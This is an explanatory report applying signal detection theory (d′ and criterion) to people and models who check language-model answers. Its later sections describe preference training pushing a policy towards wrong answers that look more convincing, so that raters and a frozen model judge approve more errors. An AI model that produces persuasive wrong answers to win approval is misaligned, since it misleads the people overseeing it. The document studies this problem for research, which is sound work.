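# Why falling rater sensitivity after preference training may reflect harder stimuli, not worse raters

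## What a sensitivity score measures when people check model answers

Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", measures how well a judge tells two kinds of thing apart. It comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, such as deciding whether a faint tone had sounded, and researchers have since applied it to memory, medical images and baggage screening. AI researchers now also use d′ to measure how well people judge whether a language model's answers are correct. A person who approves right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, and d′ rises as their approvals favour right answers more strongly.

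Developers care about this because they train language models on people's judgements, and in some experiments people were worse at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones after that training than before it. Whether this drop means the raters got worse depends on what d′ measures.

### Preference training and the approval task

Preference training means training a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's question. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores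 them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The language model being trained is called the "policy" because it acts as a rule that produces an answer to each question.

Annotators have a small and simple part in preference training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes it, they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the pick. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, because training it to score well can otherwise lead it to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert treats RLHF as one part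 of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result.

To measure how well people judge correctness, rather than which answers they prefer, researchers ask a rater to approve or reject a single answer. They then compare the rater's decision with a gold label, a verdict on the answer that they trust more than the rater's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of this task. In one, raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, which they could consult, and the gold label came from several readers who had no time limit. In the other, raters had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test cases, and the gold label was "correct" only if the program passed a full set of unit tests. Raters gave their confidence that the output was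 correct in five steps from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

Each judgement then falls into one of four cells.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Hit | Miss |
| Answer is wrong | False positive | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that raters approve. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Together with the number of correct and wrong answers, H and F determine the whole table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

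Researchers can choose which event to count as a hit, and papers differ. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), as above, accepting correct advice from an AI system is a hit, and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm (the older name for a false positive). *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models as checkers of other models' recommendations, does the reverse, counting the rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit and the rejection of a sound one as a false alarm. This convention has long been used in factory inspection and lie detection, where the faulty item or the lie is the thing to detect. When *Beyond Accuracy* reports that one checker's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, this means that H, as defined in the table, fell from 42% to 4%.

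In this report, "sensitivity" always means d′. In medicine the word means the hit rate of a diagnostic test, and in machine learning it means recall, which is also the hit rate.

### Evidence on a scale, and a threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates the theory with the example of looking down a foggy street and judging whether someone is coming. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence, which is usually larger when a person is there. This number varies between occasions even when the truth is the same, so it is sometimes misleading.

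A rater checking a model's answer is in much the same position. A quotation that matches the passage raises the evidence that the answer is correct, and a step that does not follow or a failed test case lowers it. Correct answers give more evidence of correctness on average, but some of them look weaker than some wrong answers. A plot of how often each level of evidence occurs therefore has two overlapping humps, one for wrong answers and one further to the right for correct answers. The rater picks a threshold, approves the answers above it and rejects the rest. H is the share of the correct-answer hump above the threshold, and F is the share of the wrong-answer hump above it.

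Nobody can observe the evidence inside a rater's head, so to apply the theory we assume that both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. Under this equal-variance assumption, H and F are enough to work out where the humps and the threshold lie relative to one another.

The tool for doing so is the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve's area to its left. So z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Call the centre of the wrong answers μ_wrong, the centre of the correct answers μ_right, the common standard deviation σ and the threshold t. Then

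z(H) = (μ_right − t) / σ

z(F) = (μ_wrong − t) / σ

Subtract the second line from the first and the threshold drops out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / σ

Sensitivity is therefore the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. Average the two lines instead, change the sign, and the result locates the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, in standard deviations. A rater with c = 0 has a threshold at the midpoint. A negative c means the rater is lenient and approves answers on little evidence, and a positive c means the rater is strict.

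*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a practical guide for psychologists, gives both formulas in this form and mentions that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, so that negative values mean strictness. Landy measures the threshold from the centre of the lower curve, which gives different values of c. Chen and colleagues count rejecting an error as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Most of these differences don't affect comparisons of d′ across papers, but comparing c usually requires checking the definitions first.

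Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, a rater who approves every correct answer in a small sample has no finite d′. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of approvals and 1 to each count of answers before calculating the rates. Chen and colleagues needed this correction because their checkers caught nearly every planted error.

### A baseline rater

Suppose that wrong and right answers form bell curves on the evidence scale, centred at 0 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the rater approves any answer above a threshold of 0.75. The threshold is 0.75 below the centre of the right answers, so the rater approves about 77.3% of them (H = 0.773). It is 0.75 above the centre of the wrong answers, so the rater approves about 22.7% of those (F = 0.227).

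Converting the rates to z-scores gives z(0.773) = 0.75 and z(0.227) = −0.75, so d′ = 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5 and c = −½(0.75 − 0.75) = 0.

If the assumptions hold, this rater, with a d′ of 1.5, would pick the correct answer about 86% of the time when shown one correct and one wrong answer side by side. That probability is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2.

### Why percent correct is not enough

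The obvious summary of a rater's work is the share of answers judged correctly, which is 77.3% for the baseline rater. We then move only the threshold and leave the two curves where they are. The table also includes a fourth rater, for whom right answers centre at 2 instead of 1.5.

| Rater | Threshold | H | F | Percent correct, half the answers right | Percent correct, 80% of the answers right | d′ | c |
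|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.75 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Strict | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Sharper and lenient | 0.21 | 0.963 | 0.417 | 77.3 | 88.7 | 2.0 | −0.79 |

The first three raters tell right answers from wrong ones equally well, yet on an even mix of answers the lenient and strict raters each score more than five points below the baseline. The fourth rater tells them apart better than anyone else but only ties with the baseline, because leniency cancels the advantage. The ranking also depends on the mix. When 80% of the answers are right, approving more often lifts the lenient rater's score above the baseline, even though that rater is no better at telling right from wrong.

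F by itself is no safer. In the second row it rises from 0.227 to 0.500 only because the threshold is lower, although the rise alone would look like a serious loss of judgement. To tell the difference, we also need H, which rose at the same time.

Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, meaning the threshold inspectors use for calling an item faulty. They add that the remedies based on this finding would have failed if the problem had been sensitivity.

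People who take advice from AI systems show a mixture of the two. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and looked at cases where a person's first judgement conflicted with the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right (H = 0.34), and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was correct (F = 0.20). The formulas then give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. These figures are rough because the rates are pooled over varied tasks, but they agree with the paper's diagnosis that people discriminate poorly between good and bad advice and also take too little of it, two faults that an accuracy score would not separate.

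### When the threshold leaks into d′

The threshold drops out of d′ only if the equal-variance assumption holds. Suppose instead that the evidence from correct answers varies twice as much as the evidence from wrong answers. The centres are still 0 for wrong answers and 1.5 for right ones, but the standard deviations are 1 and 2. With the threshold at 1.5, the formula z(H) − z(F) gives 1.5. If the threshold falls to 0, it gives 0.75. The computed sensitivity has halved, although the rater has only become more lenient.

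A single pair of H and F cannot show whether the standard deviations are unequal, since some pair of equal-variance curves fits any two rates. Graded ratings can, because each boundary between steps on a confidence scale acts as a threshold with its own pair of rates. If the standard deviations are equal, these pairs fall on a straight line of slope 1 when z(H) is plotted against z(F). The five-step scale that Wen and colleagues used would supply four pairs. They warn against treating the confidence values as true probabilities, because the bonus scheme discouraged raters from answering 50%, but the plot needs only the order of the steps. Simple approve-or-reject data cannot test the assumption of equal standard deviations, which Stanislaw and Todorov consider particularly doubtful.

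If the same rater checks a batch of new answers from a policy after preference training, d′ might come out at 0.9. Offered a right and a wrong answer side by side, the rater would now pick the right one about 74% of the time, down from 86%. If the equal-variance model holds, a shift in leniency cannot explain this drop. But d′ depends on the answers as well as on the rater, so the drop could come from the new answers rather than from a change in the rater.

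## Why d′ belongs to a rater and a set of answers together

In the formula d′ = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / σ, the standard deviation σ combines two kinds of variation. Answers vary: some wrong answers flatly contradict the passage and others misread a single date, so they give a rater different amounts of evidence. Raters vary too, and may notice a slip on Monday but miss the same slip on Tuesday. Landy divides the randomness on the foggy street in the same way. Some of it is external, such as the density of the fog, and some is internal, because an observer's nerve cells respond differently each time to identical input. If the two kinds are independent, their variances add:

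d′ = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / √(σ_item² + σ_rater²)

For the baseline rater, whose d′ was 1.5 with a total standard deviation of 1, suppose σ_item is 0.8 and σ_rater is 0.6. The variances, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1. If this rater became perfectly consistent, σ_rater would fall to 0 and d′ would rise to 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. To raise d′ further, the rater would need different answers or would have to get more evidence from these.

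| Term | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| μ_right − μ_wrong | Average gap in evidence between right and wrong answers | Answers and rater |
| σ_item | Spread of evidence among answers of the same kind | Mainly the answers |
| σ_rater | Fluctuation in a rater's reading of the same answer | Mainly the rater |

The gap between the centres depends on both the rater and the answers, because a made-up citation lowers the evidence for an answer only if the rater looks it up. Some models of vision include both the observer and the stimulus in the formula for d′. In *The temporal window of visual processing throughout adulthood*, the numerator of d′ is the target pattern's contrast multiplied by the observer's "gain", which reflects how well the observer picks up the target relative to the noise around it, with the product raised to a power. The denominator combines the noise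 in the image with two kinds of internal noise. Additive noise stays the same whatever the observer is looking at, while multiplicative noise grows with the strength of the input. The table has "mainly" for σ_rater because part of an observer's inconsistency can depend on the stimulus.

Vision researchers can separate these terms because they control the noise in the picture. *High internal noise and poor external noise filtering characterize perception in autism* added increasing amounts of noise to the stimuli and measured how strong the signal had to be at each level for people to reach a set standard. The observer's own additive noise is the main limit on performance when there is little added noise, but performance depends more on how well the observer filters out the added noise when there is a lot. Nobody has such exact control over how misleading an answer about a long passage is.

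When researchers pool the approvals of many raters, σ_rater also includes differences between the raters' thresholds. Raising one rater's threshold by 0.3 has the same effect on approvals as lowering the evidence from every answer by 0.3 for that rater. So if every rater has a d′ of 1.5 but their thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled d′ falls to 1.5/√1.25, or about 1.34.

### The same observer with fewer moving dots

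In the moving-dots task, an observer watches a cloud of dots on a screen. On some trials, a fraction of the dots move together and the rest move at random; this fraction is called the coherence. On the other trials, all the dots move at random. The observer says whether any dots moved together.

*Sensitivity and Difficulty*, an online tutorial from decidables, lets readers try the dot-motion task at a coherence of 0.10 and then at 0.90. At 0.10, nine dots in ten move as they would on a trial with no signal, so the two kinds of trial look alike and their evidence curves overlap heavily. At 0.90, the curves are far apart. The same person, using the same screen in the same room, has a low d′ at 0.10 and a high d′ at 0.90. The tutorial also lists causes of low d′ outside the stimulus, such as poor eyesight, a dim monitor and a distracting room, and suggests changing how long the dots stay on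 the screen.

An observer can even have several values of d′ in a single session. Landy describes an experiment in which people look for a face in a noisy picture. Trials with faces at six levels of contrast are mixed at random with trials that have no face. Each contrast has its own hit rate, but all six share one false-positive rate, so the observer has six values of d′, none of which is their "real" sensitivity.

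For model answers, the equivalent would be one set of right answers mixed with several kinds of wrong ones. If, for one rater, glaring errors centre at 0 on the evidence scale, subtle errors at 0.9 and right answers at 1.5, that rater's d′ is 1.5 for the glaring errors and 0.6 for the subtle ones. Preference training can change which of these errors appear in the answers the rater judges.

### Two causes that give the same rates

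In the dots task, the experimenter knows what changed because they set the coherence, but someone who has only approval rates from before and after preference training doesn't. Suppose the baseline rater's hit rate stays at 0.773 after training and the false-positive rate rises from 0.227 to 0.440. Then z(H) is 0.75, z(F) is −0.15 and d′ is 0.9. At least two changes would produce these figures.

In case A, the wrong answers become more convincing. Their centre moves from 0 to 0.6, while the rater's consistency and threshold stay the same.

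In case B, the answers give the same amount of evidence as before, but the rater is more erratic and more lenient. The total standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.667, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If σ_item is still 0.8, σ_rater must have risen from 0.6 to about 1.46.

| | Centre of wrong answers | Centre of right answers | Total standard deviation | Threshold | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
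| Baseline | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Case A | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.773 | 0.440 | 0.9 | −0.30 |
| Case B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 0.25 | 0.773 | 0.440 | 0.9 | −0.30 |

To check the two cases, put their values into the formulas for z(H) and z(F):

Case A: z(H) = (1.5 − 0.75)/1 = 0.75 and z(F) = (0.6 − 0.75)/1 = −0.15

Case B: z(H) = (1.5 − 0.25)/1.667 = 0.75 and z(F) = (0 − 0.25)/1.667 = −0.15

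This is no accident of the numbers. Take any pair of rates with H above F, and put the two centres anywhere, as long as the right answers are above the wrong ones. Then set

σ = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / (z(H) − z(F))

t = μ_right − σ·z(H)

The model now reproduces both rates exactly. But two rates are not enough to determine two centres, a standard deviation and a threshold, let alone how much of the standard deviation comes from the answers and how much from the rater.

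Landy explains this by pointing out that shifting or stretching the whole evidence axis leaves every response rate unchanged, so an experimenter can recover only d′ and a criterion. Researchers usually set the standard deviation to 1, but *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* describes that choice as essentially arbitrary. For case B, this convention means dividing every position by 1.667, which puts the wrong answers at 0, the right answers at 0.9 and the threshold at 0.15. Adding 0.6 to each position then gives case A.

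A larger sample would estimate H and F more precisely, but it can't separate the two cases, because both predict the same H and F. Confidence ratings can't separate them either. They can reveal unequal variances, as Section 1 explained, but every threshold in case A has a counterpart in case B with the same pair of rates, so both cases give the same straight line, z(H) = z(F) + 0.9.

Case A needs only one change and case B needs two, which is some reason to prefer case A. If the rater had become more erratic and kept the threshold at 0.75, H would have fallen to 0.674 and F would have risen only to 0.326, so a steady hit rate is evidence against the simplest kind of decline. But a tired rater might well become both less consistent and more lenient, and another kind of decline needs only one change. If the rater stops looking up citations, the right answers lose little, because their citations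 were sound, but the wrong answers look better than before, and their centre rises from 0 to 0.6. On the evidence scale this is identical to case A, even though the answers are the same and the rater has become careless. So even if we could see that the curve for the wrong answers had moved, we would still need to find out why.

Case A also shows how a change in the answers can look like a change in leniency. The rater's threshold stays at 0.75 throughout, but c falls from 0 to −0.30. This is because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, which has risen from 0.75 to 1.05. Landy's version, which measures the threshold from the centre of the lower curve, falls further, from 0.75 to 0.15. More convincing wrong answers would therefore lower both d′ and c, although a study that reports both falls may seem to show that its raters became less discriminating and more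 lenient.

### Giving each item its own score

Since d′ depends on the items as well as the person, researchers can also calculate it for each item. In a typical face-recognition experiment, people study some faces, then see a longer series and say whether each face is old or new. Usually each person gets a d′, calculated across faces. *A signal detection model applied to the stimulus* (O'Toole, Bartlett and Abdi, 2000) sets out the assumptions behind the reverse calculation, in which each face gets a d′, calculated across people. A face's hit rate is the share of people who call it old among those who have seen it before, and its false-positive rate is the share who call it old among those who haven't. The points under the two bell curves then represent different people looking at one face, rather than different faces seen by one person.

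A face with a high d′ is easy to recognise, perhaps because of a mole or unusual teeth. A face's criterion measures how strongly it draws the response "old", which depends partly on the other faces. In an example from O'Toole and her co-authors, a man with long hair may draw many "old" responses if most of the studied faces are long-haired rock stars, and fewer if most are Wall Street brokers.

They also used simulations to see how the choice of faces affects the results. Some researchers had found no correlation between the hit rates and false-positive rates of individual faces, and had concluded that people use different processes to recognise old faces and to reject new ones. In the simulations, the correlation was −1 when the faces differed only in d′ and had a neutral criterion, between 0.85 and 0.99 when they differed only in criterion, and 0.59 across the full grid of values. An experimenter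 could therefore get almost any correlation by choosing different faces, even if people recognise them all in the same way.

A single model answer cannot have its own d′, because it is right or wrong for everyone and so has either a hit rate or a false-positive rate, but not both. A face can have both because it can be old for one person and new for another. Researchers can still compare answers by how many raters approve them. If 40% of a group approve one wrong answer and 10% approve another, the z-scores are about −0.25 and −1.28, so the first is about one standard deviation more convincing to this group. Researchers can also calculate a d′ for each question from the approval rates of one right and one wrong answer to it.

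### Judges, speakers and statements in lie detection

Lie-detection researchers have long scored both the people judging and the items they judge. In the usual experiment, judges watch recordings of other people, called senders, and decide whether each is lying or telling the truth. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, describe four scores from such an experiment. A judge's ability is the percentage of correct decisions, and a judge's credulity is the percentage of senders the judge believes. A sender's detectability is the percentage of judges who decide correctly about that sender, and a sender's credibility is the percentage who believe the sender. Credulity and credibility measure how far judgments lean towards "true", regardless of who is lying.

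The best-known comparison of these scores is a 2008 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which covered 247 samples and separated real differences between people from measurement error. Law and colleagues report its estimates of coefficient alpha, which measures how consistent a score is across items or judges. Alpha runs from about 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. It was 0.13 for judges' ability, 0.43 for their credulity, 0.67 for senders' detectability and 0.75 for their credibility. If some judges were generally good at the task, those who did well on truths should also have tended to do well on lies, but the correlation between the two was −0.09. Bond and DePaulo concluded that judges hardly differ in ability and that senders influence the result more.

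The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman disagreed. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported their view that a small number of people with long experience of certain kinds of lie detect them very accurately. O'Sullivan said that large differences appear "if you pick your subjects appropriately". She published a comment on the meta-analysis, and so did Pigott and Wu. Bond and DePaulo replied to both comments in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008).

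The two sides' claims are partly compatible. If one person in a thousand were right 80% of the time and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation of real ability would be less than one percentage point, and an analysis of ordinary samples could easily miss the difference. Such people are also hard to find because the best scorer in a large group has often been lucky. Gary Bond therefore assessed his experts twice in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008). From the students and law-enforcement staff who watched statements by paroled felons, he identified two correctional officers who were more than 80% accurate in the first assessment.

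Law and colleagues ran two studies of their own. In the first, 123 English-speaking students judged twelve recordings of people speaking German, which none of the students spoke fluently. The researchers thought differences in ability might show up if the judges could not follow the words. In the second, 117 people in Germany judged eighteen recordings in their own language. Alpha for judges' ability was 0.15 in the first study and 0.03 in the second. Alpha for senders' detectability was 0.94 in the first and 0.97 in the second.

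These figures exaggerate the contrast, because alpha rises with the number of judgements behind each score. A sender's score averaged more than a hundred judgements, and a judge's score only twelve or eighteen. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard correction, converts each alpha to the reliability of a single judgement. That reliability is about 0.01 for judges and 0.11 for senders in the first study, and about 0.002 and 0.22 in the second. Senders still matter far more than judges, but no single judgement is very reliable.

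The spread of scores in the German study leads to the same conclusion. The share of judges who got a recording right ranged from 18% to 90%, and with 117 judges per recording, luck accounts for little of that range. The judges' own scores ranged from 33% to 83% correct, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. If all the judges had been equally able, luck alone would still have given a standard deviation of about 10 points on eighteen recordings of such varied difficulty.

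Average accuracy was 45.4% in the first study, significantly below chance, and 55.7% in the second. Understanding the language may have helped, but the two studies shared only three recordings, so the second set may have been easier. Law and colleagues suggest that the below-chance score in the first study may have come from senders whose manner did not match their honesty, such as liars who looked sincere.

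In these studies most senders appeared in only one or two recordings, and in the first study only one sender both lied and told the truth. If judges believe a lie from such a sender, we can't tell whether the sender lies well in general or whether that one lie was convincing. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023) separated the two by analysing several statements from each sender, with more than 45,000 judgements in total. *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing* (Young, 2023) describes the design. Eighty students and staff at Miami University each made two true statements, speaking well of someone they liked and badly of someone they disliked, and two false ones, speaking badly of someone they liked and well of someone they disliked. Almost 3,000 judges each watched sixteen statements, balanced by the speakers'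 race and sex and by the type of statement.

Volz and colleagues found that differences between statements explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, while differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. The data did not support the claim that accuracy depends on the sender. This corrects the earlier claim that people vary more in their skill at lying than in their skill at spotting lies. Judges did differ little, but the apparent difference between good and bad liars was, at least in these data, mostly a difference between statements, since the same person could tell a convincing lie and an unconvincing truth.

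Of the 21%, 16.8 points come from whether the statement was true or false. Judges believed 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies, so they were right about 71% of the truths and only 31% of the lies. That gap accounts for about 16% of the variance in accuracy, even if all lies are equally convincing. So most of the effect of statements comes from the judges' general tendency to believe people. Only about 4 points come from other differences between individual statements, though that is still hundreds of times the share due to judges' ability.

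The judges did differ in other ways, accounting for 12% of the variance in whether a statement was called true or false and 46% of the variance in confidence. In signal detection terms, they differed in their thresholds and hardly at all in sensitivity. Yet their sensitivity had little room to vary. Belief rates of 71% and 69% give a d′ of about 0.06 and a c of about −0.52, which means that the judges could barely tell truths from lies. When the items offer so little usable evidence, even a gifted judge can do little better than the others. Programs and passages offer much more evidence to a rater checking them, and some people know more about programming or read more carefully than others. The lie-detection results show that items can matter far more than raters, but the ratio will be different for model answers.

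### Estimating items and raters together

Adding raters to a study does not make up for having few items. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* warns that experiments with few senders may not replicate, because senders vary more than judges. If a thousand raters judge only ten wrong answers, and two of those happen to be unusually persuasive, the study will produce a very precise estimate of an unrepresentative false-positive rate.

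Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend a model that estimates variation among judges and senders together. In a basic version applied to model answers, the z-score of the chance of approval is the sum of the rater's leniency, how convincing the answer is compared with others of its kind, and, if the answer is right, the rater's sensitivity. They criticise the usual practice of averaging over senders first because it biases the estimate downwards and understates its uncertainty by treating the senders in the experiment as the only ones that matter.

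The baseline rater shows how large that bias can be. Treating the spread among answers as noise gives a d′ of 1.5/√(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.5. A model that estimates each answer separately removes σ_item from the denominator and gives 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 for the same rater and answers. If one paper reports 1.5 and another reports 2.5, the difference may therefore come entirely from the choice of model.

If several raters judge each answer, such a model also provides evidence, absent from the pooled rates, that helps distinguish case A from case B. In case B the raters have become more erratic, so they agree less about which answers are convincing, and the spread among answers shrinks from 1.33 to 0.55 times the rater's own noise. In case A the ratio stays at 1.33. But this comparison works only if the new answers vary as much among themselves as the old ones did, and training might change that too. It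 also cannot identify a group of raters who have all stopped looking up citations. Anchor items, a fixed set of answers that raters judge in every condition, avoid both problems because the answers stay the same.

### Differences between people and changes over time

The lie-detection studies compare people with one another, so they don't show whether a rater's ability stays constant. Suppose a hundred raters all have a d′ of 1.5 in March and 0.9 in June, on the same answers. The raters don't differ from one another in either month, but every one of them has got worse. Raters can also differ widely from one another while each stays the same for years. Volz and colleagues analysed a single set of statements for each judge, so their result of less than 0.01% doesn't show how the same judges would have done after a month of the work. Gary Bond did assess the same people a second time, but he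 chose them because they were exceptional.

Comparing people is more useful when different groups of raters judge the answers from before and after training. The fall in d′ then can't be explained by individual raters getting worse over time, but the groups may have differed from the start. If researchers assign raters at random, any such difference is due to chance and tends to shrink as the groups get larger.

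## How preference training changes the wrong answers raters see

Preference training can lower d′ without changing the raters, because it changes the answers they read. The policy may still get a question wrong but give a more convincing wrong answer. Or it may learn to answer some questions correctly, and if its errors on those questions were easy to spot, the remaining errors are harder to spot on average. The false-positive rate, F, rises in both cases, and we cannot determine which happened from H and F alone. The difference matters in practice because raters miss more convincing errors more often, whereas fixing errors leaves fewer for them to miss.

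### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Preference training rewards approval rather than correctness. This usually favours correct answers, since they tend to look better. But if every answer the policy produces to a question is wrong, the reward can only favour the wrong answers that look better.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to a question and we keep the one the reward model scores highest. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the score correlates at 0.6 with convincingness, 60% of that advantage carries over, so the kept answer is on average about 0.6 × 1.03 = 0.62 standard deviations more convincing than the average wrong answer. This is close to case A in the previous section, where a shift of 0.6 in the wrong answers lowered d′ from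 1.5 to 0.9.

However, the 0.62 is in standard deviations among the answers, while the 0.6 is in total standard deviations, which include the rater's own inconsistency. For the baseline rater, the spread among answers was 0.8 of the total, so choosing from four answers moves the wrong answers by 0.49 total standard deviations, and choosing from six reproduces case A.

| Wrong answers to choose from | Average score of the highest | Gain in convincingness (SDs among answers) | Shift on the rater's scale | d′ |
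|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

(The table ignores the fact that selection also makes the wrong answers slightly more alike.)

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible because the automatic reward that Wen and colleagues used for programs correlated at 0.59 with their raters' judgements. However, that figure covers right and wrong programs together and could be lower among the wrong ones. Real training also differs from selection because it changes the policy itself and may produce answers that the original policy would almost never have written. The calculation shows only that choosing among a few answers with a mediocre reward is enough to produce a large fall in d′.

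### Right answers can gain too

All this assumes that the right answers stay where they are. If training makes every answer clearer and better organised, right answers will look better as well, and d′ depends on the gap between the two kinds. For the baseline rater, whose total standard deviation is 1:

new d′ = 1.5 + (gain of right answers − gain of wrong answers)

new c = −½ (gain of right answers + gain of wrong answers)

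So d′ falls only if wrong answers gain more than right ones.

| Gain of right answers | Gain of wrong answers | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.773 | 0.440 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.911 | 0.440 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.911 | 0.291 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

In the second row, both kinds of answer gain 0.6. Sensitivity stays at 1.5 and c falls to −0.6, so researchers would probably report that the raters had become lenient, even though their threshold stayed at 0.75. F rises to 0.440 in both rows, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from F alone.

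Wrong answers may gain more approval than right ones, partly because right answers may already be near the ceiling. If a judge approves 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, better presentation can add at most 4 percentage points to the right answers but up to 35 to the wrong ones, so most of the reward for better presentation comes from wrong answers. The ceiling limits d′ less, because raising approval of right answers from 96% to 99% adds 0.58 to z(H). But training rewards that gain only slightly, and a study needs many right answers to detect it.

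The other reason is that the policy may be unable to find the right answer. Answering correctly is often the simplest way to win raters' approval, but when the policy can't, it can only gain more approval by making its wrong answers look better.

Preference training can also raise d′, because training against an imperfect judge discourages right answers that the judge wrongly rejects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning against a fixed, faulty checker, splits the probability of a correct answer into a part the checker accepts and a part it rejects. Total correctness falls whenever the rejected part shrinks faster than the accepted part grows. The hit rate then rises, because the checker accepts a larger share of the remaining right answers. Unless F rises enough to cancel this, d′ goes up while the policy gets worse at the task.

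Published data show gains of both kinds. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) follows two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training. The same three language models served as raters throughout, so the raters could not change. The table compares each open model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, with the same model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and MATH500 competition problems. H, F and d′ are calculated from the paper's results.

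| Policy and problems | H before and after DPO | F before and after DPO | d′ before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, GSM8K | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 2.18 → 2.06 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 1.72 → 1.64 |
| Tulu, MATH500 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 1.38 → 1.56 |
| OLMo, MATH500 | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 1.21 → 1.50 |

F rises in all four rows, but d′ falls only on the easier GSM8K problems, where raters already approved about nine in ten right answers. On the competition problems, approval of right answers had room to rise, and it rose more than approval of wrong ones. The ceiling argument predicts this pattern. However, the falls on GSM8K are small and could easily be noise, since each benchmark supplied only 200 questions, which leaves about 36 wrong answers from Tulu after DPO.

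### Tests with a frozen judge

The clearest test of whether training makes errors more convincing uses a language model as the judge, which rules out fatigue and loss of interest. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgments. For each GSM8K question, the model wrote four answers and judged each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then paired an answer it had accepted with one it had rejected and used DPO to push the model towards the accepted one. When all four answers were wrong, this pushed the model towards the wrong answer it had found more convincing.

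Zhou also told the model to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. On the 1,319 test questions, accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after, but the share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%. In the run for which Zhou reports the judge's error rates, F rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while H stayed at about 0.96. By the formulas in Section 1, d′ fell from about 1.41 to 0.50 and c fell from −1.09 to −1.56.

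One model served as both policy and judge, so training might have changed the judge too. Zhou tested this on 128 of the questions by freezing the judge as it was before training. F still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the fall in d′ came from changes in the answers.

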